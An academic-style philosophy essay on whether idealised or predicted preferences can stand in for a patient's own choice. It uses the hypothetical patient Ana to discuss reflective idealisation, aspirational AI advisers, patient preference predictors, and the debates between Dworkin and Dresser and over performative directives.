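Subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why they should then appeal to desires she would have only after ideal reflection. He compared correcting desires to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, he argued, correcting a person's desires makes sense if they are a means of detecting what is good for her, but then her desires don't make it good, and subjectivism is false.

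A subjectivist could say that idealised desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that plausible answers are not enough to recommend a theory, and that patching a theory until it gives the answers people already wanted is ad hoc.

Sobel offers a different reason to idealise. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Sobel argues that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and that only a desire that would survive an accurate picture is really for the marriage she would get. He compares idealising to a careful taste test, in which the organisers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the ice creams to find out which flavour someone likes best. They don't need a prior view about which flavour ought to win.

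Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because a person may feel alienated from a good that only her idealised self wants. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to find it alien. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good and don't feel that the answers threaten who they are.

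Sobel's reply is persuasive where Ana is wrong about what an option involves. If she refuses ventilation because she thinks it is always permanent, she is refusing something other than what her doctors are offering. But the reply justifies only giving her a more accurate picture, not deferring to a cleverer Ana or one with more willpower. It therefore supports the part of Yudkowsky's proposal about knowing more, but not the part about being more the people we wished we were. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't provide an accurate picture, so his reply depends on how well his own example of the first kiss can be answered.

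Another response accepts the comparison with the watch. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* says Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to approximate the good, not to define it. On that reading, idealising makes sense. But a prediction of Ana's idealised preference is then only evidence of what is good for her, and her doctors could set it aside if they had better evidence.

### Preferences that nobody has thought about

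In *Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously* (2006), the economist Robert Sugden argues that unconsidered preferences also deserve respect. He holds that people have an interest in being free to get what they want, even when their wants are unstable and unexamined. If Ana feels like a second glass of wine with dinner, the waiter doesn't need to know whether she would still want it on reflection.

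Sugden later argued, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, against what they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without those mistakes. Suppose a man in a cafeteria chooses between cake and fruit, and takes whichever is at the front of the display. He may know everything relevant about both and reason perfectly well, but feel more like eating whatever he sees first. If so, he has made no mistake, and correcting for mistakes would not reveal a fixed preference.

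A critic could object that nobody thinks we should respect the thirsty man's unexamined wish to drink from Loeb's glass of poison. Sugden could reply that we should tell him what is in the glass. By the same reasoning, when Ana is 70, her doctor should correct her if she is wrong about ventilators, but shouldn't require her to pass a test of reflection before her refusal counts. Sugden's argument offers much less guidance after the stroke, because it concerns the freedom of people who can act on what they want.

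### Two arguments heard in different orders

Even if the doctors could give Ana full information and unlimited time, her reflection might not lead to a single result. Suppose she is undecided, with equal scores for treatment and comfort care, and will consider two arguments.

One argument is that most people who become dependent adapt to it and come to value lives they had dreaded, so horror at the prospect is a poor guide to what the life would be like. The other is that Ana's horror when she imagines being unable to answer her friends shows what she cares about most. On this argument, if she became content and no longer missed talking to them, she would have lost what made her life worth prolonging.

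Each argument weakens the other. If she accepts the one about adaptation first, she has learned to distrust her horror, so the one about her friends has little effect. If she accepts the one about her friends first, the evidence about adaptation sounds to her like a description of the loss she fears. Say that an argument moves her by 30 points if she hears it first and by only 10 if she hears it second. Let *g* be the lead that treatment has over comfort care:

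$$\text{adaptation first: } g=0+30-10=20\qquad\text{friends first: } g=0-30+10=-20$$

So she ends up wanting treatment in one case and comfort care in the other, though she has heard exactly the same things. More reflection needn't bring the two results together. Suppose that whenever she reviews both arguments, she gives full weight to the one that supports her current view and a third of the weight to the other. Her new lead is then

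$$f(g)=\begin{cases}30-10=20 & \text{if } g>0\\ 10-30=-20 & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

Whether she starts a review at 20 or −20, she finishes it where she started. Both results are stable, and in either case she can explain why the opposing argument doesn't move her.

A defender of ideal reflection may call this a bias that a perfect reasoner wouldn't have. It would be a bias if Ana were merely stubborn, but each argument, if sound, is a reason to discount the other, so she needn't be making a mistake at any step. Giving both arguments full weight would leave her at zero, undecided. To do better, she would need to know which argument should undermine the other, and that is most of what she was trying to find out.

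The defender could instead say that an idealised preference has authority only if every good route leads to it. In Yudkowsky's terms, Ana's wishes show spread. He says that when spread and muddle are too great, his system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. This rule is reasonable, but it means ideal reflection will often give no answer in the hard cases for which people wanted it.

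### Predictions that nobody can score

Nobody has ever completed ideal reflection, so developers can't check their predictions against real idealised preferences, though they could use a substitute. Suppose a company pays volunteers to spend a weekend discussing end-of-life care with experts, and trains a model that correctly predicts what 85% of new volunteers say on Sunday evening. To treat its predictions as idealised preferences, the developers have to assume that further reflection would continue in the same direction. But two models that predicted the Sunday answers equally well could give different predictions for a year of thought. The company also chose the experts and the timetable, so the 85% figure measures how well the model predicts the effects of that programme.

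A simulation has the same problem. If a developer's system always processes facts about adaptation before imagined scenes, all thousand runs will predict that Ana wants treatment. If the developer reverses the order, they will all predict that she wants comfort care, and if the order is random, they will split about evenly. A doctor who saw only the first set of results might mistake their consistency for accuracy.

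The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists forms of idealisation including full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, and greater intelligence, willpower, dispassion or empathy. Developers can't include all of these, because they may lead to different choices. With more willpower, Ana might endure a long treatment that the actual Ana would give up. With more empathy, she might think mainly of her exhausted sister and refuse it. Which of these two versions of Ana is the better judge is a normative question, and the developer can't settle it by collecting more data about her.

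Yudkowsky wants people's wishes to govern how the system extrapolates those wishes, too. But Ana's present wishes about extrapolation may rest on the same ignorance as her wishes about treatment. If the developer first idealises her wishes about extrapolation, someone still has to decide how to idealise them.

The difficulty is smaller when the imagined reflection changes little. Predicting whether Ana would accept a ventilator if she knew that most patients like her come off it means adding only one fact to what she knows. Developers can test such predictions by giving the fact to people who lack it and asking them again. Yudkowsky himself advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at it and too fond of interfering for others' good. On his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees,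 his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a powerful genie that would fulfil a fatal wish after a warning, but a hospital's prediction software is much more like the meddling friend.

### An adviser for the person Ana wants to be

Developers could design an AI adviser around the person the user says she wants to become, rather than around a perfect reasoner. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers personalised advisers of this kind. The adviser would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online activity, and build two models: a "digital duplicate" that represents her as she is, and a model of her aspirational self, the person she wishes she were. When she asks whether to eat the meat dish that a generous host has offered, the adviser gives the answer it predicts will bring her closer to her aspirational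 self, who may be a strict vegetarian.

People's aspirations can be vague, contradictory or unrealistic, and they change. Lang calls the resulting difficulty the anchoring problem. An adviser that holds its user to the values she began with may obstruct a real change of mind, while one that accepts whatever she says now may help her to excuse every lapse.

Suppose Ana tells such an adviser at 68 that she wants to face death calmly and without heroic treatment. A year later she is in hospital with a chest infection and asks for every available treatment. The adviser reminds her of what she said, and she answers that this isn't who she wants to be. The adviser may have misunderstood her originally, she may have changed, or she may still have the ideal and be disowning it because she is frightened. Lang suggests that "I never wanted that" usually means the adviser's model of the person was wrong,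 and "I no longer want that" usually means the person has changed. But someone who is frightened or deceiving herself can say either.

To tell these apart, Lang uses Callard's account of weakness of will, in which a weak-willed person is torn between two ways of valuing that she can't occupy at once. She endorses the dominant one when she deliberates, but acts on the other. Lang wants the adviser to support the dominant one by default, but not always, because a new aspiration can begin as the weaker of the two. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Ana's request for treatment could be a lapse, or the first sign that she values her life more than she had thought.

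Lang proposes that the adviser reason alongside the user. It would ask Ana what she was thinking and feeling when she made the request, and whether her ideal had ever seemed too demanding before. She could question the adviser's account of her too, and it would have to explain its doubts. The more sudden and unexplained a change is, the more explanation the adviser would expect. Ana would have to prove only that her aspirations have changed, not that the new one is good. If the conversation settled nothing, the adviser would leave its models as they were until it learned more.

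This is a sensible way to treat someone with time to talk, but it is harder on a woman who is short of breath at midnight, since she may have changed her mind completely and be unable to argue for it. Leaving the models unchanged in unclear cases isn't neutral, because the adviser keeps working towards her old ideal. Lang acknowledges that the approach needs further work for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion.

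Lang also concedes that developers can't leave everything to the user. The adviser needs some theory of how values change and what counts as a lapse. If Ana could replace that theory, the adviser would have to use the old theory to approve the new one, and adopting the new one would remove its grounds for the approval. So its developers must choose a theory for her, as they must choose what counts as ideal reflection.

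The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang answers that this is a problem only for advisers that dictate. When Ana is torn between two ways of valuing and no argument can settle the matter, she has to decide, and an adviser that reasons with her leaves the decision to her. But if her decision settles what she aspires to, the adviser had nothing definite to predict beforehand. Its developers could ask her afterwards whether the advice was true to her, but Lang warns that users who trust an adviser too much may accept its description of them and then gradually come to fit it.

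Lang gives the adviser less authority than someone who decides on the user's behalf, and all his safeguards depend on Ana being able to answer the adviser. After the stroke, the adviser still has its model of the calm woman she hoped to become at 68, but it can't ask her whether she still hopes for that.

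## Whether a prediction can stand in for a choice a patient cannot make

After the stroke no adviser can reason with Ana, but her doctors still have to decide about the ventilator. Suppose the refusal she signed at 70 covers ventilation only if she is dying, and her doctors think she could survive the pneumonia. They would then normally ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to decide as Ana would have decided. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard et al., 2022) cites a classic version of this standard, under which the surrogate should make the decision Ana would make "if the patient miraculously were to awaken for a few moments".

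The case for using a predictor starts from this practice. To respect Ana, her doctors should do what she would have decided. Her relatives can try to work out what that is, but relatives guess wrong in a third or more of cases, according to a review cited by Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve relatives' guesses. If a model predicts patients' decisions better than relatives do, its output should count, because doctors who ignore it will more often give patients treatment they would have refused or withhold treatment they would have wanted.

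The doctors already act on guesses when they listen to Ana's sister. The argument is only that a better guess deserves at least as much weight as a worse one, so it doesn't require them to treat a prediction as if Ana had made a decision. An opponent has to show that the model's guess isn't better, or that relatives have a say for some reason besides their accuracy.

Many relatives aren't trying to guess what the patient would choose. In one study that *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites, 78% of surrogates (mostly white, educated American women) focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, so a better prediction of those preferences might not change what they decide.

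### What the predictors would learn from

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed a database that would use what similar patients want in similar situations to predict what a patient wants. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, worked out how to build such a tool, which they called a patient preference predictor. They would start with a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. Most are about the respondent, including her age, religion, health, attitude to death and experience with incapacitated people. Six are about general goals, such as whether she would want to prolong her life even if its quality were lower.

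The remaining questions are about whether she would want various treatments, each described by its burden, the condition it might leave her in, and how likely and how lasting that condition would be. Some older questionnaires instead cover whether a patient with dementia would want, say, gallbladder surgery. Rid and Wendler think this reveals little, because people want surgery for its results. An answer that leaves out the expected result records a derived preference without the beliefs behind it.

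A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their answers. In Rid and Wendler's example, a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering enough to reason, remember and communicate. The model would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she wants. Rid and Wendler would use the model only when nobody knows what the patient wanted and it is unclear which treatment is best for her.

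A hospital could give the prediction more or less influence. If it is a discussion aid, the doctor tells Ana's sister that, for example, 90% of people like Ana want a ventilator in this situation, and the sister decides. If it is a weak default, the doctors follow it unless the sister gives them some reason to think Ana was different. If it is a strong default, they follow it unless she has clear evidence, such as a letter in which Ana discusses this very situation. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler also describe the more radical option of using the prediction in place of a surrogate.

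In 2018 Lamanna and Byrne proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would apply machine learning to the health records and social media profiles of whole populations. It would estimate how confident doctors can be that a patient would consent to a treatment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence that algorithms can judge someone's personality from Facebook likes better than a spouse can. This evidence is encouraging for the proposal, but two people with the same personality may want very different things in intensive care.

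*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, 2024) proposes taking a large language model, already trained on a vast amount of other people's text, and training it further on the patient's own material. For Ana, this would include her emails, posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors. Before her stroke, she could also have answered questionnaires or played games that made her trade one outcome against another, and afterwards her relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she was about both.

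Earp and colleagues had not built such a system in 2024, but two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, have since helped to build a prototype with somewhat different methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the prototype's developers report it does at least as well as relatives usually do.

### Statistics about other people

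Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John object to the population-based predictor because it relies on facts about other people. Sharadin connects this objection to a problem about evidence in law. In a standard example, a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence of who owned it is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Many people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that basis, although it probably owned the bus. Similarly, doctors who learn that 80% of women like Ana refuse ventilators seem to learn nothing about Ana herself. On a strong version of John's view, they should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have taken into account, and she is unlikely to have considered statistics on what other women her age wanted.

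The comparison with the court is imperfect because a court that lacks good evidence can dismiss the case, while Ana's doctors have to either use the ventilator or withhold it. If they know nothing else about her, it would be strange to ignore what most people in her position want.

A more serious problem is that a population-based predictor makes its mistakes about unusual people. Suppose 80 of 100 women like Ana would refuse the ventilator and 20 would want it. A predictor that knows only what these women have in common predicts refusal every time, so it is right about the 80 and wrong about the 20. If relatives guess correctly for 70% of each group, they are right about 70 women, including 14 of the 20 who want the ventilator. Switching from relatives to the predictor would raise the number of correct guesses from 70 to 80, but would leave every woman who wants the ventilator without it.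 *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that Rid and Wendler's own claim about accuracy concerns an "average person".

Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor doesn't need Ana to resemble other people of her age and background, because it uses information about her. This is a real improvement, but the prediction still depends on data about other people. Ana probably wrote hundreds of emails about sailing and few about ventilators. If the model predicts that she would refuse a ventilator because she wrote about sailing alone, it is relying on a pattern it learned from strangers, that people who write about sailing alone tend to refuse.

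Earp and colleagues (2024) discuss a standard they associate with Collin O'Neil. A prediction should rest on information that the patient would regard as properly related to her preferences, or at least wouldn't reject. Ana would presumably accept a prediction based on her remark that a life without conversation would be no life for her, but she might well reject one based on sailing. Since a personalised predictor could use either, her doctors would have to find out what its prediction was based on.

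### Whether the doctors need her reasons

Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preference, which people can do because they know her and her story. Earp and colleagues answer with the case of a grandfather who doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of a full mental recovery. His family can respect this wish without knowing the reason for it. Nobody accuses a daughter of disrespect if she reports a preference her father told her last week but can't explain it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

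This is a good answer to the claim that a prediction is worthless without reasons. But reasons also allow others to spot mistakes. If Ana's sister knows that Ana would refuse only because of the nephew's story about drowning, she can tell the doctors that he exaggerated. Doctors who learn only that Ana would refuse have no way to find out that her refusal would rest on an exaggeration.

Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could also supply reasons. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that his friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The family can check that the email exists and consider how far it applies.

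They can't tell from the email whether the prediction depended on it, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for an output it reached some other way. Developers could apply the withdrawal test by retraining the model without the email, but an unchanged prediction wouldn't prove that the email had played no part.

Even if the email had nothing to do with the prediction, it would still be evidence about the man who wrote it. For patients who leave behind thousands of messages, finding a passage like this may be the most useful thing such a model can do. Ana's sister and her doctors could then interpret the passage themselves without having to trust the model's overall prediction.

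### The person she appeared to be online

Several critics doubt that someone's online writing shows what she really wants. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh observes that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see. Ana might post cheerful pictures from her cardiology appointments and share articles about people who beat the odds, but privately tell one friend that she is tired of all of it. A model trained mostly on the posts would predict that she wants to continue treatment.

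Earp and colleagues point to research in which people who felt able to express their "true self" online also posted more often and revealed more. Developers might then be able to tell whose posts to trust from how often and how openly they post. This seems optimistic, because the research links posting habits to how people describe themselves, and someone can post revealing things every day and still leave out what she thinks about dying.

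They reply more convincingly that people also present themselves selectively in ordinary care planning. With her sister beside her in the clinic, Ana might stress that she wants to be there for her family and not mention that she wants to be left in peace. So online writing isn't uniquely unreliable, but a doctor who suspects that Ana is performing can ask the sister to leave the room and then ask Ana again, which nobody can do with a post from six years ago. Earp and colleagues also propose interviews, questionnaires and health records as alternative sources, and would let people exclude social media. If Ana's interviews and posts supported different treatments, a doctor would have good reason to prefer the interviews.

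### When there may be nothing to predict

Ana may never have formed a preference about being on a ventilator for two weeks after a stroke. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss the worry that people may sometimes form preferences only once they are in the situation and talking to a particular doctor. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at only 60% to 80%, and argues that nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit.

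Defenders have responded with a more ambitious model. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's outlook might change in different circumstances, using evidence about how similar people's reactions compared with their expectations. If people who dreaded dependence usually mind it less than they expected, the model could correct for this error in Ana's case.

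A prediction helps less if Ana's preference would depend on what her doctor mentioned first, as it did with the arguments about adaptation and her friends. Even a perfect simulation would find no single answer about what she would have decided. A predictor should then report that there is no single answer, but language models' answers tend to sound equally confident whether or not there are good grounds for them. Earp and colleagues want their predictor to express its uncertainty. It would also need to distinguish Ana being torn from the model having too little data about her, since both could come out as 50%. More data might help if the model has too little, but if Ana was torn, the doctors have to decide on some other basis, such as what would be best for her.

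### What patients and relatives say they want

Wendler, who helped propose the predictor, also led the first survey on whether patients want one. About 60% of the patients asked took part. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% of the 1,169 respondents would want doctors to include a predictor in decisions about them if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% were opposed. Supporters hoped it would help them get the treatment they preferred or make things easier for their families. The survey was about the population-based predictor, so it doesn't show that people would let a company or a hospital read their emails.

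Relatives also support predictors, on certain conditions. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had experience as surrogates, and 21 supported using predictors. The other five said they wouldn't because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny patients expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Doctors were more hesitant in a German survey that Earp and colleagues cite. They worried about predictions nobody could explain, though they also expected AI to make decisions more objective.

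Someone might accept that a model guesses better and still want her sister to decide. Earp and colleagues respond with evidence that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what they want. These patients understood the drawback, so relatives matter to them for a reason besides accuracy. An opponent of the original argument needed to show that some patients have such a reason. If Ana was one of them, she would have objected to doctors overruling her sister because a model guesses better, even if they gave her the treatment she would have chosen.

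Mainz makes the more general point that many people have strong preferences about how others find out what they want. Ana, for example, might not want anyone to infer her wishes from her emails. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people choose which data it uses. For patients who never stated these preferences, they suggest that the predictor might infer them too. But to find out whether Ana would have objected to a model reading her emails, the hospital would have to let the model read them.

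Letting relatives choose whether to use the predictor causes another problem. Rahimzadeh fears that a sister who disagrees with the model will feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons, and that a family can avoid the pressure by not consulting the model. They also hope that disagreement with the model will reveal hidden motives, including financial ones. In Ana's case, the choice not to consult it could keep such a motive hidden. Her nephew stands to inherit her house, and if he is her surrogate, he can decline to use a model that might predict she wants treatment. This check on motives would work better if Ana had decided beforehand whether her doctors should see the prediction.

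### Which Ana the model should reproduce

Ben Schwan asks whether a predictor should aim for the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits her values. They think doctors shouldn't deny intravenous drugs to an unconscious patient whose terror of needles was so strong that she could never have agreed to an injection.

That seems right about needles, but it changes their original argument, which was that respecting the patient means deciding as she would have decided. She would have refused the injection. It also makes the predictor harder to test. Developers can compare its output with what people say they would choose, but a model that correctly predicts the refusal now gives the wrong answer. Someone also has to decide which of Ana's fears belong to her values. Her dread of dependence might be like the fear of needles,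 or it might express what she thinks makes life worth living. People who try to predict what she would want after ideal reflection face the same choice.

Ana's records raise a further difficulty, because they contain two sets of values. Suppose her emails go back 30 years before the stroke. She wrote at a steady rate, and her messages favour treatment for the first 23 years and comfort care for the last seven. If every message counts equally, only 23% of the evidence favours comfort care. Developers could instead give older messages less weight, so that a message loses half its weight every *h* years. The share of the weight that favours comfort care is then

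$$\frac{1-2^{-7/h}}{1-2^{-30/h}}$$

With a half-life of ten years, the share is 44%, and the model still predicts that she wants treatment. With a half-life of five years, it is 63%, and the model predicts comfort care. Developers of a language model face a similar decision, although a language model doesn't count votes in this way. Earp and colleagues explain that developers can make some records more influential by showing them to the model more often during training. They propose doing this for medically relevant records, and a developer could do the same for recent ones.

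Their stated aim is to find the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, which suggests following Ana's later preferences. The law usually treats wills this way, but someone who makes a new will knows that she is replacing the old one. If Ana drifted towards comfort care, no message marks when she gave up her earlier view. And if she spent her last two years repeating her nephew's stories, giving recent messages more weight also gives his influence more weight. Her doctors can't tell from the dates of her messages which of these happened.

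### Ana after the stroke

All these proposals assume that the doctors should be guided by Ana as she was before the stroke. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about reflecting on one's preferences) gave the best-known defence of this assumption in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy and enjoyed painting, music and peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, years earlier and while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia.

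Dworkin thought doctors should respect the document in which Margo refused treatment. Treatment would serve her experiential interests, which are her interests in enjoying herself. But she also has critical interests, which are her interests in living a good life by her own convictions about what makes a life good. Because she can no longer form or revise such convictions, Dworkin held that the ones she had when she still could should decide whether she is treated.

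Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied to Dworkin in 1995 that people who sign advance directives often know little about what dementia will be like, and can't change their minds once they find out. She also doubted that most people plan their lives around convictions, as Dworkin imagined, since many take things as they come. She thought doctors should give much more weight to the patient in front of them, who can still enjoy her life and would lose it if they followed a directive to withhold treatment.

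Suppose that since the stroke Ana has smiled whenever her sister arrives, and likes to sit where she can see the water. A model trained on her old emails predicts that she would refuse the ventilator. Letting that prediction settle whether to ventilate her means siding with Dworkin, however accurate the prediction is. Dresser could make more use of a model that predicted whether Ana would be frightened on the ventilator and whether she would enjoy her days afterwards. Earp and colleagues partly accommodate Dresser's view, because they think doctors should find out an incapacitated patient's current wants, as a clue to her earlier preferences and perhaps because they matter in themselves.

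The disagreement is smaller if Ana's remark about a life without conversation was only a prediction that she would be miserable. Her contentment would then show that she was mistaken, and even someone who respects her convictions would have little reason to hold her to the remark. But if she was stating an ideal, in Bykvist's sense, her contentment doesn't count against it. Her emails might show which she meant, so they are worth searching before anyone uses the remark to predict a refusal.

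If she did mean it as an ideal, more data about her will not settle whether it outweighs her enjoyment of the view. Dworkin's example also involved a signed document. His appeal to critical interests could extend to convictions that doctors merely infer, but it is less clear that doctors who follow a model's inference about Ana's decision are honouring a decision of hers.

### Children who have never been able to decide

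Wilkinson and colleagues consider patients who have no earlier competent self whose wishes could be followed. They base their main example on the British case of Hannah Jones. In the example, Hannah is 12, and chemotherapy for leukaemia has damaged her heart. Her doctors recommend a transplant and expect her to die within months without one. She refuses, and insists that she won't change her mind. The real Hannah later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

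Suppose a model had correctly predicted this when she refused. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the prediction could have been about what the adult Hannah would choose if she could travel back and decide for the girl, or about whether the adult would be glad of what the doctors did. These can differ because how the doctors treat her may change who she becomes. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given Hannah space to reconsider, and that she might have remained opposed to the operation if her doctors had forced it on her. And as with ventilators, only survivors can report how they feel about the decision.

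Even a correct prediction would not have the role that defenders give to predictions about adults. Wilkinson and colleagues think a competent adult can plausibly have a right to decide what happens to her after she loses capacity, provided she hasn't changed too much by then. She has a stake in that future and hopes others will respect her wishes. But the adult Hannah doesn't exist when the doctors have to decide, and she may never exist unless they overrule the girl. Wilkinson and colleagues find it incoherent for the doctors to overrule the girl on the authority of someone who would exist only because they did so.

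They conclude that predicted preferences can help doctors judge what is best for a child but can't replace that judgment. Hannah's later preference is good evidence about her interests because she will know her own life well. But it could be mistaken, as when a child grows up to believe that vaccines do more harm than good. Doctors would also have to choose the age at which to predict her preference, since a woman may see the same operation differently at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life.

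A model that predicts the preferences of an adult like Ana has to be more accurate than relatives who are trying to guess the same thing. For a child, the model has to improve on a judgment about what is good for her, and Wilkinson and colleagues find it hard to say whether an 80% accurate prediction of her future wishes would do that.

Wilkinson and colleagues see the most promise in using a preference predictor for adolescents who can't yet decide for themselves but will be able to later. For very young children, there is too little personal information and too much time for things to change. They would give the predictor no formal role for children who will never gain the capacity to decide. If an adolescent already has that capacity, doctors could show her the prediction and let her think about it. Whether doctors could also use it to overrule her depends on whether she has the same "right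 to be wrong" as an adult, which Wilkinson and colleagues leave open.

A model might predict Hannah's preferences at 18 and Ana's before the stroke with the same accuracy. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, the prediction about Ana can still have a kind of weight that the one about Hannah lacks, because Ana was once able to decide for herself. But she may never have used that ability on the question her doctors now face.

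## Whether only an actual choice can authorise

Suppose Ana's sister, her oldest friends and the hospital's model all correctly predict that Ana would refuse a ventilator. On one view, her doctors still have no refusal to obey, because a choice is an act that settles a matter, and even an accurate prediction only describes what that act might have been. Similarly, everyone at a wedding may know that the bride will say yes, but the registrar still has to ask her, and she isn't married if she faints before she can answer.

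The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances like the bride's performative, because a person does the thing by saying the words in the right circumstances. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock applied the idea to medicine in *Deciding for Others* (1989), claiming that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary" (quoted by Florian Funer and Christin Hempeler in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). When Ana signed her refusal at 70, she withdrew her doctors' permission to ventilate her if she was dying. An email telling a friend that she dreads ventilators is evidence about her, but on this view neither the email nor a model's inference from it withdraws permission.

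Funer and Hempeler rank the grounds on which others may decide for a patient. Her expressed preferences come first, then preferences inferred from her values and past choices, and then her best interests. A predictor only helps with inferred preferences, so they place it below a directive however accurate it is. Their epistemic reason is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, and their normative reason is that signing it was an act of self-determination.

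The epistemic reason doesn't always hold. Suppose Ana had instead spent five minutes at 61 filling in a form that refused ventilators in all circumstances, then forgotten it. Over the next fourteen years, she emailed friends about how glad she was for people who had recovered on ventilators. A model trained on those emails might be a much better guide than the form to what she would choose now. If the form is only evidence, her doctors should follow the model. If it was an act of refusal, it stands until she withdraws it, and they would have to let her die even though she would probably have withdrawn it.

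A defender of the performative view can avoid this result by allowing that a directive lapses once its author has clearly changed her mind. But her doctors would have to infer the change from her emails, so they could use a model to help show that the directive has lapsed, though not to make a new one for her.

Funer and Hempeler want developers to put as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such help have had limited success, and cite a research summary that found no evidence that planning care in advance makes people more likely to receive care that fits their goals. This is a serious problem for those who value directives for their results. Those who value them as acts of choice have less reason to give them up, but should still worry if hospitals don't find or follow them.

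### Whether respect comes in degrees

Funer and Hempeler accept that doctors who follow an inferred preference respect the patient's autonomy to some extent. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, doubts that a prediction can help anyone respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost it. He argues that respecting autonomy is different from delivering the right treatment. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, similarly point out that a decision could match a patient's wishes by chance. If a doctor tossed a coin and so withheld the ventilator Ana would have refused, the doctor would not have respected her.

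A doctor who consults a well-tested predictor does better than that, because she is trying to find out what Ana would want. Starke and Jox also hold that only another autonomous agent can fully respect someone's autonomy, but the doctor is an autonomous agent. But they expect that once a model proves more accurate than relatives, nobody will feel able to disregard it, and its predictions will determine the decision in practice.

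Annoni also argues from patients who can still decide. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument as follows. If doctors could respect Ana's autonomy after her stroke by matching her presumed preferences, they could have respected it the same way before the stroke. A doctor could then have given her a placebo without telling her, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. That would plainly violate her autonomy, so respecting autonomy can't consist in matching preferences.

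Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy lies on a spectrum and requires different things in different circumstances. While Ana can choose, her choice has priority, and a secret placebo undermines it. When she can't, doctors should look to her directive and then to the values she held while competent. This respects her autonomy more than relying only on what others think is best for her. They add that if respect always required explicit consent at the time, many accepted practices would violate autonomy, including advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious people.

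The reply deals with the placebo case, because that doctor could have asked and chose not to. The list of accepted practices is less convincing, because people who sign directives, donate tissue or start a course of medicine have all done something earlier that the later treatment relies on. The emergency patient is the only one who may have done nothing beforehand.

Annoni accepts that using predictors may honour a patient's unique identity and relieve her relatives, but whether it also respects her autonomy could make a difference to Ana. Suppose her doctors think the ventilator would give her two contented years by the sea, and the model predicts that she would refuse it. In medicine, respect for autonomy normally takes priority over the doctors' view of what would benefit a patient. Following the prediction may have some of that priority if it respects her autonomy, but if it only honours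 her identity, somebody has to explain why that should outweigh two contented years.

Annoni's argument also applies to relatives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, observes that prediction seems futile to those who think of autonomy as sovereignty, because it doesn't help the patient form and express a decision. A guess by the patient's sister doesn't help her do this either. Anyone who rejects a predictive model for this reason therefore has to explain what purpose substituted judgment serves.

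### What hypothetical consent can do

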